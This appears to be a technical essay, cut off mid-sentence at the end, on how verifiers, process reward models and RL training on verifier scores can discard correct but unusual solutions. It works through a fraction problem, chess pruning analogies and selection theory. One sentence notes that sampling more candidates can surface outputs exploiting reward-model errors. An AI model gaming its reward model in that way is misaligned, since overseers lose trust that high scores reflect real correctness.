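# How verifier-guided pruning removes unusual but correct actions

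## How scorers choose among candidate outputs, and what "unusual but correct" means

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next word and sampling one, so it can produce many different solutions to the same question, some right and some wrong. Developers have one model, the generator, write many candidate solutions, and a second component, the scorer, rate them to decide which to keep. A scorer meant to judge correctness, whether by fixed rules, tests or another model, is called a verifier. Pruning means dropping a candidate before it is finished, so the rest of it is never generated.

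In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of a set of school arithmetic problems and returned the one their verifier rated highest. This improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. But accuracy measures how often the returned answer is right, so we can learn little from it about which correct solutions the verifier passed over. If a verifier tends to give low ratings to correct but unusual solutions, accuracy hardly changes as long as one ordinary correct solution remains.

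### One problem, four points of selection

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem about a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. The usual solution is to call the numerator x, set x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, and multiply out to get 5x = 6x − 14, so x is 14. A less usual solution starts from the ratio. Any fraction equal to 2/5 has the form 2k/(5k), so 5k = 6k − 7, which makes k equal to 7 and the numerator 14. An easy mistake when multiplying out is to forget to double the 7, which gives 5x = 6x − 7 and the wrong answer 7.

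Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions, of which 80 take the x route correctly, 3 take the k route correctly, and 17 are wrong. A scorer can act on them at four points.

The simplest method is best-of-N, which generates N complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used 100 candidates, and Lightman and colleagues used up to 1,860. Lightman and colleagues' scorer estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities together. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77 and ten give 0.60, so a longer solution scores lower than a shorter one even when no single step looks worse. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this slight bias against longer solutions. In the fraction example, best-of-N keeps one solution and discards 99, at least 82 of them correct, but a user who only wants the number 14 loses nothing.

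Step-level beam search applies the scorer before solutions are finished. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a cycle in which the generator writes K partial solutions, the scorer ranks them, and the top b each receive K/b new continuations, bringing the total back to K. The cycle repeats until the surviving solutions are complete. Suppose K = 8, b = 2, and one of the eight openings is "write the fraction as 2k/5k". If two openings that use x outscore it, the search drops the k approach after one line. Because that solution was never finished, a researcher can't go back and check whether it was right, as they could with a discarded solution in best-of-N.

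Scorers also filter training data. Before their main experiment, Lightman and colleagues had a model write solutions, kept those that reached the correct final answer, and trained the generator on them to teach it a step-by-step format. All 83 correct solutions to the fraction problem would pass that filter, including the three unusual ones. If a developer kept only the top-rated solution to each problem, the next model would train on just one solution per problem.

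In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the standard form for rewards from an automatic verifier (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A correct output y to a prompt x receives v(x, y) = α, and any other output receives 0. Training then maximises the average of v minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting distribution. In one common algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions, and each receives an advantage equal to (its reward − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation. With α = 1 and six correct solutions out of eight, each correct one gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The k route gets the same reward as the x route when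 it is sampled, but at 3% per attempt it appears in only about 22% of groups of eight.

### Kinds of scorer

Scorers differ in what they rate and in where their standard comes from.

| Scorer | What it rates | Source of its standard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | A final answer | A reference answer and rules for comparison; no training |
| Unit tests | A finished program | Inputs and expected results written by a programmer; no training |
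| Outcome value model | A partial solution | Sampled solutions with a label for a right or wrong final answer |
| Process reward model (PRM) | Each step of a solution | Labels on single steps, from people or from sampled continuations |
| Preference reward model | A whole response | Choices that people or AI systems made between responses |
| Model acting as judge | A response or its steps | A language model's general training plus instructions, sometimes with extra training on judgements |

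An answer checker grades only the final answer, so an unusual method doesn't affect the grade. Its errors come from how the answer is written. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic checking occasionally misgrades a solution. Unit tests have a similar weakness, because a correct program can fail if it lists its results in a different order from the one the test requires.

With an outcome value model, the route to an answer affects the score. Yu and colleagues define the score as the estimated probability of reaching a correct answer from the partial solution, which in practice means the probability when this particular generator continues it. If the generator finishes correctly 85% of the time after an opening with x but only 30% of the time after "2k/5k", because it has had little training on the second, a perfectly accurate value model would rank the k opening lower. Pruning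 would then remove that opening even though it is valid.

PRMs inherit the rules their labellers followed. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels from people who were instructed to mark a step negative unless it was correct, reasonable and contained only easily checked computations. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a similar rubric, which counts a step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort or obscure references. So a correct step that is hard to check can be labelled negative in the training data. The rubrics don't show how often this happens. A step can also be hard to check without being unusual, although an unfamiliar argument will often be both.

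Because human labels are expensive, many developers use sampled continuations instead. The generator finishes the solution several times from each step, and the label is either the share of attempts that succeed or a yes if any of them does. Pan and colleagues warn that such estimates can be too low and lead a search to discard potentially correct paths early. For example, if the generator completes a valid step successfully 5% of the time, sixteen attempts all fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, and the step goes into the training data as a bad one.

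Preference reward models are trained to predict which responses raters prefer, with no separate measure of correctness. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asks raters to compare two chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 8 and explains "helpful" as whatever the rater personally finds more useful. Developers commonly fit scores r to such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A model acting as a judge writes a critique or verdict, which makes its reasons easier to inspect, but Pan and colleagues list known biases towards the judge's own outputs and towards responses in a particular position.

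### Sound and unsound pruning in chess

Alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs have used for decades, skips only branches that cannot change the decision. The program searches a tree of moves and replies, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose it has found a move that guarantees White a score of +1, and then finds that Black has a reply to a second move that holds White to −2. The program can stop examining the second move, because Black's other replies could only lower its score further, and it already scores worse than the first.

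Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, went further and had a computer check proofs that several such algorithms return correct values. They also studied two variants that reuse stored results from earlier searches. They proved one correct and found a counterexample to their correctness criterion for the other.

Null-move pruning speeds up search but can discard correct moves. The program lets the side to move pass its turn, then runs a shallower search. If the position is still so good for that side that the opponent would have avoided it, the program cuts the branch. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) explains that this method assumes passing is never the best option. The assumption usually holds, but it fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. If White can win with a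 quiet king move that puts Black in zugzwang, the program tests the resulting position by letting Black pass, finds that Black stands well, and wrongly drops White's move. Zugzwang is rare in the middle game but fairly common in endgames with few pieces, so programmers switch the method off there.

Unsound pruning can still be worth using. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu note that programs with this kind of pruning had won every World Computer-Chess Championship since 1992. Their own method keeps searching at slightly reduced depth where the standard method would prune immediately. On 434 positions with a forced mate in four, the standard method with the same depth setting found 379 of the mates and theirs found 431. The standard method probably missed mates more because its shallow search overlooked threats than because of zugzwang, since the test sets excluded positions in which a side had only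 king and pawns.

Learned scorers prune unsoundly, because a low score is a prediction, not a proof, that a path will fail. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction between a PRM, which predicts whether a step is good, and a programmed check, which tests a stated condition. Chess programmers know what assumption null-move pruning makes and can name the positions that break it, but nobody has written down the assumptions of a trained verifier. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked well with a much larger generator, and took this as a hint that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Such heuristics could well fail on some kinds of solutions, as null-move pruning does in zugzwang positions.

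### Three meanings of "unusual"

An output can be rare in what the generator writes, in the scorer's training data, or among people, as when it reflects a minority reading of an ambiguous request. Discussions of lost variety easily mix up these kinds of rarity, but evidence for one kind doesn't establish the others.

Solutions that the generator rarely produces also tend to be rare in the scorer's training data, because developers usually build that data from the generator's outputs. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to sample multiple solutions to each training problem from the generator, label each one correct or incorrect, and train the verifier on the labelled solutions. *LeanPRM* (2026) points out that step labels are also based on model-generated solutions, whether the labels come from human judgement or sampled continuations. If the generator takes a particular route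 to a solution once in a thousand attempts, 100 samples for that problem will miss the route about 90% of the time.

Scorers do not always reject rare solutions. Lightman and colleagues show a trigonometry problem, to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their generator solved in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two of 1,860. The PRM ranked a correct solution first. However, the researchers picked this example to show a success, and correct solutions were rare because the problem is hard and the right order of identities is not obvious. Each step uses a textbook identity that was presumably common in the PRM's training. By contrast, the fraction problem is easy and has many correct solutions, among which the k route is unusual.

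Lightman and colleagues chose to show their labellers solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these were the most informative. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end correctly, though 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. Complete correct solutions of every kind are therefore scarcer in the PRM's training data than in the generator's output.

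Rarity among people matters most where no answer key exists. If four raters in five prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score higher by ln 4, about 1.39. When best-of-N uses that scorer to choose between the two, it always returns A, so the fifth rater's preference never appears in the output. In mathematics, a step that a model rarely writes may be ordinary to people. For example, a pupil who learned ratios before algebra may find it natural to start with 2k/5k, even if a given model seldom does.

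### Rejected, or never written

A scorer can discard a correct output only if the generator produced one. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct, so it is the highest accuracy any scorer can reach by selecting among those outputs. If the generator solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the trigonometry problem, that chance is about 84% with 1,860 samples and under 10% with 100. Someone who drew 100 samples and got no correct answer would usually have no reason to blame the verifier.

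Coverage can also shrink before scoring. Cobbe and colleagues found that as they trained their generator longer, its single best guess kept improving but its coverage over 100 guesses fell sharply, so they stopped training after two passes through the data.

The same distinction between generator and selection failures applies at every step of beam search. A valid path is a partial solution from which a correct answer can still be reached. Yu and colleagues attribute a failure to the generator when some step offers no valid path, and to selection when valid paths were available but none survived. They completed each path 4 times for the easier problems and 16 times for the harder ones, and counted it as valid if any completion was correct. This test is least reliable for unusual paths, which the generator may rarely complete correctly. Reinforcement learning makes the two kinds of failure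 even harder to separate, because a solution rejected in one round becomes less likely to be generated in the next.

A false negative is a correct output that the scorer rejects or ranks too low to survive. The important question is whether an unusual correct output is less likely to survive than a common correct output to the same problem. Counting false negatives does little to answer this, because best-of-100 keeps only one output and so produces at least 82 false negatives on the fraction problem, whichever output it keeps.

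Suppose a scorer picked one of the 83 correct solutions at random. Three of them use the k route, so it would be picked 3.6% of the time. Random selection has no bias against the k route, but would nearly always discard it because it is rare and only one solution can be kept. If a real scorer returned the k route in 1% of the runs that ended with a correct solution, its ratings would be removing unusual solutions more often than rarity alone explains.

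## What theory predicts when candidates are chosen by a noisy score

Best-of-N favors neither unusual nor ordinary correct solutions if the scorer gives both the same distribution of scores. If 1% of a generator's correct solutions take an unusual route, best-of-N then returns that route in 1% of the runs that end correctly, whether N is 10 or 10,000. Wrong candidates don't change this share, because they displace both kinds of correct solution at the same rate. Strong selection can make unusual solutions rarer than they already are among the generator's correct solutions only if their scores are distributed differently from those of ordinary ones.

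### Lower scores and noisier scores

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance that the top-scored of N candidates is correct. The same algebra works for any kind of candidate. Let ρ be the share of candidates that are unusual, g(y) the density of their scores, and H(y) the fraction of all candidates that score below y. The chance that best-of-N returns an unusual one is

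N · ρ · ∫ g(y) · H(y)^(N−1) dy.

The integrand is the chance that an unusual candidate scores y while the other N − 1 all score less, and the integral adds this up over every possible y.

This example leaves out wrong candidates for now and sets ρ to 1%. Ordinary scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unusual scores follow the same curve shifted down by 1. At a score of y, the shift multiplies the density of unusual candidates by e^−(y + ½). This factor is 0.61 at a score of 0, 0.05 at 2.5 (about the best score among 100 ordinary candidates), and 0.013 at 3.85 (about the best among 10,000). A larger N therefore raises the score of the chosen candidate, and unusual candidates are scarcer relative to ordinary ones at higher scores. The second row of the table shows an 18-fold loss at N = 100 and a 73-fold loss at N = 10,000.

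| Scores of unusual candidates (1% of the pool) | Returned at N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as ordinary ones | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean lower by 1 | 0.15% | 0.054% | 0.014% |
| Same mean, standard deviation 1.5 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 42% |
| Mean lower by 1, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7% |

The third row shows the opposite case, where the scorer isn't biased against unusual candidates but scores them less precisely, perhaps because its training data contained few of them. Some get scores that are far too high, and best-of-N selects those. If only 20% of the unusual candidates are correct and the scores don't separate them from the wrong ones, then at N = 10,000 about a third of all returned answers are both unusual and wrong.

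Economists and computer scientists have studied both cases in hiring. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) considers two groups of applicants with the same spread of true ability, and an employer who measures one group less accurately. If the employer ranks applicants by estimated ability and hires fewer than half, the accurately measured group is under-represented. The paper proves that hiring both groups at equal rates raises the average ability of those hired. It contrasts this with an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which the employer divides one group's true quality by some factor greater than 1. This is a form of score deficit, and the fix is to guarantee places for the undervalued group.

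A real scorer could easily have both faults, as in the last row of the table. The share of unusual outputs first falls below 1%, because the lower mean matters most in a small pool, then rises above 1% as the pool grows and the wider spread matters more. The same scorer could therefore appear biased against unusual outputs in a test at N = 10 and biased towards them at N = 10,000.

The effect grows with N because the system picks the highest-scoring candidate. Iyengar also analyses a verifier that only accepts or rejects, and a system that returns a random accepted candidate. If the verifier accepts 90% of ordinary correct solutions and 45% of unusual ones, the unusual share of correct answers halves, whatever N is. Coarse scores behave similarly in large pools. If a judge rates candidates from 1 to 10 and the system breaks ties at random, the unusual share settles at the share found among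 candidates rated 10.

Softening the choice has a comparable effect. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) compares best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is its score and β sets how strongly scores count. In a large pool, a score deficit of 1 lowers an unusual candidate's odds of being picked by a factor of e^β. This factor is about 2.7 when β = 1, and it doesn't grow as more candidates are drawn. However, soft selection also passes over more of the candidates that deserve their high scores.

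### When a calibrated scorer removes correct answers

A scorer is calibrated if 70% of the candidates it rates at 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Selecting by a calibrated score can still discard every correct unusual solution. Suppose ordinary candidates are correct 70% of the time and unusual ones 20%, and the score depends only on which kind a candidate is. Scores of 0.7 and 0.2 are then perfectly calibrated. A pool of 90 ordinary and 10 unusual candidates contains, on average, 63 correct ordinary candidates and 2 correct unusual ones. Picking the highest score always returns an ordinary candidate, which is correct 70% of the time. Returning an unusual candidate in a tenth of runs would lower that to 65%.

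This isn't a problem if the user wants one answer and doesn't care about the method, but it becomes one in two situations.

A calibrated scorer can still miss available information. Suppose two of ten unusual solutions are correct and the scorer, unable to tell them apart, rates each at 20%. A scorer that checked the algebra might rate the two correct solutions near 1 and the eight wrong ones near 0. It would also be calibrated, and the two correct solutions would then compete with the ordinary ones on equal terms. Calibration only requires ratings to be right on average, so a developer can't use it to show that a scorer examines unusual work carefully.

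Keeping an unusual candidate can also help when the system keeps more than one. Suppose it can return two answers, and an ordinary answer is right 70% of the time and an unusual one 20%. If ordinary answers tend to fail together because they misread the problem in the same way, two of them include a right one only about 70% of the time. An ordinary and an unusual answer that fail independently include one 76% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.8). But if the ordinary answers also failed independently of each other, two of them would include a right one 91% of the time. Whether to keep the unusual candidate therefore depends on how much the ordinary ones fail together, which scoring each candidate separately doesn't measure. The same applies to a beam of partial solutions or a set of training examples.

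Correcting for noise can also bring back the deficit. An employer who knows that some estimates are unreliable should pull them towards the average before ranking. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) analyses this kind of ranking by expected quality and finds that expected quality varies less among the candidates measured with more noise. For example, suppose true quality has variance 1 in both groups, and measurement error has variance 1 for ordinary candidates and 4 for unusual ones. About one ordinary candidate in 160 then has an expected quality above 1.77, compared with one unusual candidate in 26,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) recommends a related remedy for best-of-N called "pessimistic" selection, which lowers candidates' scores where the scorer is uncertain. If scorers are least certain about unusual outputs, this protects users from the errors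 in the third row of the table by moving towards the second row.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't preserve variety. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-N, but only in terms of the quality of the returned output. Suppose a scorer ranked every correct solution above every wrong one and, among correct solutions, ranked those using algebra above those using ratios. It would return a correct solution whenever the pool contained one, but would return a correct ratio solution only when the pool had no correct algebraic one.

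### Losing every valid path in one step

A search that prunes chooses among candidates at every step, not only at the end. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) gives a lower bound on how often a search guided by a process reward model (PRM) loses all its valid paths.

They model the PRM's score for a partial solution as its true value plus a bias and noise. The bias is fixed for each partial solution and never exceeds a set limit. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and independent across candidates. Both the limit on the bias and σ may shrink as the solution gets longer, because a nearly finished solution is easier to judge than one that has just begun.

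Theorem 1 covers the greedy case, in which the search keeps only the top-scored candidate. Let there be m valid and n invalid candidates. Γ is the largest gap, before noise, between the score of any valid candidate and that of any invalid one. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Then, for any number λ,

P(the search keeps an invalid candidate) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^m · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^n].

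The proof sets a cutoff λ above the best noise-free score among the valid candidates. The first factor is the chance that no valid candidate has noise greater than λ and so passes the cutoff. Noise above Γ + λ is enough to lift any invalid candidate past the cutoff, even the lowest-scoring one, so the second factor is a lower bound on the chance that at least one passes. When both happen, the search picks an invalid candidate. The two factors multiply because the noise is independent, and since the inequality holds for every λ, one can choose the λ that gives the highest bound.

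Suppose there are 2 valid and 62 invalid candidates, and the valid ones are better by two standard deviations of the noise (Γ = 2σ). The best λ is then about 0.14σ, which makes the factors 0.31 and 0.64 and gives a lower bound on the loss of about 20%. This bound is loose, because direct integration gives a loss of about 40% when all valid candidates are equally good and all invalid ones equally bad. A valid candidate outscores any particular invalid one 92% of the time, but it must outscore all 62 to be chosen.

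In this theorem, underrating an unusual route counts as bias. If the only two valid candidates are unusual and the PRM underrates both by one unit of noise, Γ falls to σ and the bound rises from 20% to 56%. But if one of the valid candidates is ordinary and scores well, the search can keep it, drop the unusual one, and still count as a success. Joo and Klabjan bound the probability of losing all valid paths, and a particular route can be lost much more often. In the fraction problem, the choice between x and 2k/5k also comes at an unfavourable point, the first line, where their model allows the most noise.

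### More steps and wider beams

If each step preserves a valid path 97% of the time, the chance of still having one after 30 steps is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Joo and Klabjan prove a general version of this result for greedy search, allowing the risk of losing every valid path to differ from step to step and depend on what came before. Their experiments run for at most 30 steps.

Once a greedy search holds a valid partial solution, many of its continuations may also be valid, so later steps may be much safer than a choice among 2 valid and 62 invalid candidates. Applying the 20% bound 30 times would therefore be too pessimistic. Joo and Klabjan's Theorem 2 accounts for these valid continuations by assuming that each continuation stays valid with probability p. The search then fails either because all N continuations are invalid, which has probability (1 − p)^N, or because an invalid one outscores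 the valid ones. At p = 5% and N = 64, all the continuations are invalid about 4% of the time. Raising N makes this rarer but also adds invalid candidates that might score highly by chance. Both kinds of failure can be more likely on an unusual path, if the generator seldom continues it correctly and the PRM underrates it.

The compounding argument assumes that mistakes are permanent. But the definition of a valid path, read literally, covers nearly every partial solution, because a model can always write that its last step was wrong and start again. The theorem therefore fits models that seldom retract a step, and its predicted losses are probably too high for models that often do.

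Keeping more candidates makes the search less likely to lose every valid path. With a beam of width w, that happens only if at least w invalid candidates outscore all the valid ones. In the bound, the chance that at least one invalid candidate passes the cutoff becomes the chance that at least w do, which is a binomial tail. For the same 2 valid and 62 invalid candidates, a beam of four lowers the bound from 20% to about 6%, and the directly computed loss from 40% to about 12%. But ordinary paths can still take all four places, so a wider beam protects an unusual path less than these figures suggest.

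### Whether a larger pool hurts

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ask how many candidates a search should compare at each step. They assume one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones, a quality gap Δ, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, which is zero on average. The best of the wrong ones gets the largest of n − 1 draws, and for large n that is about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). When this bonus exceeds Δ, the top wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. Setting the two equal gives the largest useful pool,

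n̂ = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²).

With Δ = 2.33σ, the formula gives a largest useful pool of 16 candidates. In the experiments, each of k paths produces k continuations, so the pool is k² and the largest useful beam width is 4. Because the formula is exponential, this limit is very sensitive to the scorer. If the one correct candidate is unusual and the scorer rates it σ too low, the effective gap falls to 1.33σ, the useful pool shrinks to 3 and the beam width to 1. On this account, a beam width tuned on ordinary solutions could be far too large for unusual ones.

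I think this overstates the danger in most settings because it assumes there is only one correct candidate, however large the pool becomes. Dalal and colleagues describe this as the hardest case and treat n̂ as a cautious estimate. Normally, a generator that draws more candidates also draws more correct ones. With Δ = 2σ, a single correct candidate ranks first about 32% of the time in a pool of 100 and 4% in a pool of 10,000. If 1% of candidates are correct instead, a correct one ranks first about 27% of the time in the smaller pool and 90% in the larger. The formula puts the largest useful pool at 8 in both cases. The pessimistic assumption fits best when a search has already narrowed to a few paths and only one is still valid.

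Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the case of a fixed share. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among correct candidates exceeds the highest among wrong ones. If both sets of scores are Gaussian with equal variance and the correct ones have the higher mean, accuracy tends to 1 as N grows. If the wrong ones have the larger variance, accuracy tends to 0, however far apart the means are. A higher mean for correct candidates with a larger variance for wrong ones gives a rise followed by a fall, with the turn at roughly

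N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong.

This pattern is common in real scores. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to rate 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. In about 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher mean score and wrong ones had the larger variance. On school arithmetic, one model gave correct responses a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, and wrong ones a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5. With those values, more sampling should start to hurt near 120 samples. Yet with that model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at 32 samples to 39% at 8,192, while on the problems where more sampling did harm, it fell from 16% to 5%. Average accuracy can therefore improve while accuracy on some problems steadily falls, so a researcher looking for lost solutions would have to examine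 problems one at a time.

Other recent theory bounds how far best-of-N falls short of the best achievable policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* derives a bound that grows with the reward model's largest error on any output, so one badly misjudged response is enough to weaken the guarantee. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds best-of-N suboptimal for average reward but, up to a logarithmic factor, optimal for win rate, meaning how often its output beats a rival's in a direct comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that a larger N may make it easier to find outputs that exploit a reward model's errors. These results all concern output quality, so a method could satisfy any of them and still return the same kind of good answer every time.

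### Errors shared by similar outputs

Much of this theory assumes that noise is independent and Gaussian, and neither assumption holds well. Yano and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on one set of competition problems. For one of their reward models, the scores of correct responses passed a test of fit to a Gaussian on 45% of problems, and those of wrong responses passed on 23%. With a skewed Gaussian, the pass rates rose to 65% and 43%. The shape matters because best-of-N depends on the extreme upper end of the scores, where a fit to the bulk of the data is least reliable. The 18-fold and 73-fold losses above depend on the Gaussian shape as well as on the deficit.

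The assumption that a verifier's errors are independent is the more serious problem. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small language model write eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics questions and measured whether a rule-based verifier's errors clustered by question. The correlation was 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots, but Xin cautions that some of the clustering may reflect the difficulty of the question and not the form of the answer. The study also measured only errors in checking final answers, so the correlation for a PRM could be quite different.

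Model-based judges share errors too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Averaging over more judges would not remove these shared errors.

The effect of correlated errors on the predictions depends on which candidates share them. If the scorer overrates every candidate for a problem by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. If a correlation of 0.53 came entirely from an error common to all 64 candidates in the earlier example, only the remaining noise would affect the choice. The chance that a greedy search loses both valid paths would then fall from 40% to about 11%.

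The result changes if the scorer's errors are shared within each kind of candidate but independent between kinds. Suppose all 62 invalid candidates make the same mistake, which the scorer misjudges by one amount, and it misjudges both valid candidates by another. There are then two independent draws of noise instead of 64, and the loss is about 8%. But widening the beam from one to four no longer reduces the loss, because when one invalid candidate outscores the valid ones, all 62 do. When each candidate's noise was independent, the wider beam cut the loss by more than two-thirds.

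Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that their first model ignores the tendency of similar partial solutions to get similar errors. Their second model includes it by treating the PRM's error as a smooth function, and they use this model to design a search that avoids filling the beam with near-copies. Shared error also limits how much extra sampling can help an unusual route. If a scorer underrates openings that use 2k/5k because of what they have in common, drawing fifty of them instead of five makes it only slightly more likely that one will survive.

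## What theory predicts when a model is trained on the scores

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged. If the 2k/5k solution to the fraction problem scores too low to be selected, the generator still writes it in 3% of later attempts, and a developer can recover it by improving the scorer. Training on the scores changes the generator, so a solution that keeps scoring too low eventually stops appearing, and then even a perfect scorer can't select it.

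### The distribution that training aims for

The usual training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution. Let π_ref(y) be the starting model's probability of writing output y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, find the best π with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, every output satisfies

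r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] − μ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the total 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds that any other π falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. There is therefore only one optimum, and maximising the objective amounts to matching it.

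Soft best-of-N with a large pool produces the same kind of distribution, except that its β multiplies the score, while the β in training divides it. One round of training to the optimum therefore penalises an output no more than soft best-of-N of matching strength does. But if a developer starts another round from the trained model, the exponential factor applies again, so after three rounds an output has been penalised three times.

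Z cancels when one compares two outputs, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If both solutions earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their ratio stays the same, whatever β is. Suppose a perfect verifier gives correct solutions to the fraction problem a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. At the optimum for β = 0.1, wrong answers nearly vanish, the x route rises from 80% to 96.4%, and the unusual k route rises from 3% to 3.6%.

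Unequal rewards drastically change the ratio between the two routes. If a learned scorer gives the k route a reward 0.5 lower than the x route, then at β = 0.1 the ratio falls by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and the model writes the k route about once in 4,000 attempts. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 changes the ratio by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

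A biased verifier can therefore do far more damage in training than in one-off selection. In one-off selection, accepting 90% of ordinary correct solutions but only 45% of unusual ones halved the unusual share. In training, those rates become average rewards of 0.9 and 0.45, and at β = 0.1 the gap cuts the ratio of unusual to ordinary correct solutions by a factor of 90. This assumes that the verdicts vary at random, or that the model can't learn which unusual solutions pass. If it can learn this, it shifts to the unusual solutions that pass, and the loss is again about half.

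*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training with an imperfect verifier and finds that errors only slow learning down, as long as the verifier accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. But the model gives every correct solution the same false-negative rate, so the result doesn't cover a verifier that rejects unusual correct solutions more often than common ones.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because e^(r/β) is never zero and every output the starting model could produce therefore keeps some probability. The mathematics is right, but a solution that appears once in 10⁴³ attempts is lost in practice.

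### Correct solutions that a group misses

The optimum depends on the reward of every possible output, but a real training run only uses the rewards of the outputs it samples. A solution with probability 1% appears in a group of eight samples only 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of the time. It gets more chances when training returns to the same problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, made 20 passes through their data with eight attempts per problem each time, or 160 attempts per problem in all. If a solution's probability stayed at 1%, it would have an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160 attempts. If its probability stayed at 0.1%, that chance would be 15%.

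Gai and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this problem. They once sample N solutions from the starting model and check them with a perfect verifier. Correct solutions in the sample get an estimated reward of 1, and everything else gets 0, including correct solutions that the sample missed. They assume training reaches the exact optimum for these rewards.

The first proposition, selection bias, is that a correct solution with a higher starting probability is more likely to gain from training. A solution gains only if the sample contains it, so with N = 8 the x route is almost certain to gain, while the k route gains only 22% of the time. When the sample misses the k route, its estimated reward is 1 lower than the x route's, and at β = 0.1 its probability relative to the x route's falls by a factor of about 22,000.

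The second proposition, reinforcement bias, assumes instead that every correct solution receives its reward. A correct solution's gain in probability is then proportional to its starting probability. On the fraction problem, the x route gains 16.4 percentage points and the k route gains 0.6. Gai and colleagues describe this as amplifying the model's existing preferences, but both routes grow by about a fifth, so the ratio between them stays at 80 to 3. Of the two biases, only selection bias changes the mix of correct solutions.

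These numbers also overstate selection bias in practice. GRPO takes a small step after each group and then samples again, so one unlucky group isn't decisive. The model's outputs also share parameters, so rewarding one version of the k route probably makes other versions more likely.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often a single step misses a rare solution. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. Let μ be the probability of a correct answer and τ the probability of the rare correct solution. The chance that a group of N produces an update but doesn't contain the rare solution is

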